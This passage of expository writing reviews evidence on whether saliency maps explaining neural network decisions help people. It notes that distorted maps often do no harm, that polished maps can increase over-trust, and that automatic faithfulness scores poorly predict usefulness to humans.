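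Badly distorted maps often did no harm. In one study, people judged ages from photographs of faces about equally well with normal and distorted maps. Accurate maps could still matter in other tasks, because here people already knew where the face was, and the hard part was estimating an age from the wrinkles. In a quality-control task with simulated explanations, people who had to find a fault did worse with misplaced highlights than with none. The quality of a map is likely to matter when the user needs to know where to look.

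Better-looking maps can make people less careful. Müller cites one study in which well-placed maps led people to agree with the network whether it was right or wrong. Another suggested that people were more likely to copy a network's errors when its explanations were easy to use. A developer who chooses a method by asking users which maps they like could make this problem worse.

Automatic scores did not reliably predict how useful maps were to people. Müller reports that the scores typically disagreed with human studies. Colin and colleagues found this for faithfulness measures. HIVE found it for overlap with the areas people consider important, as did Nguyen and colleagues. The fox experiment suggests why a faithful map may not help. If a network uses the same part of the face for both species, the map will highlight that part each time without showing what the network detected there. A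 removal test could confirm that the network used the face, but only an experiment with people could establish whether knowing this helps them.
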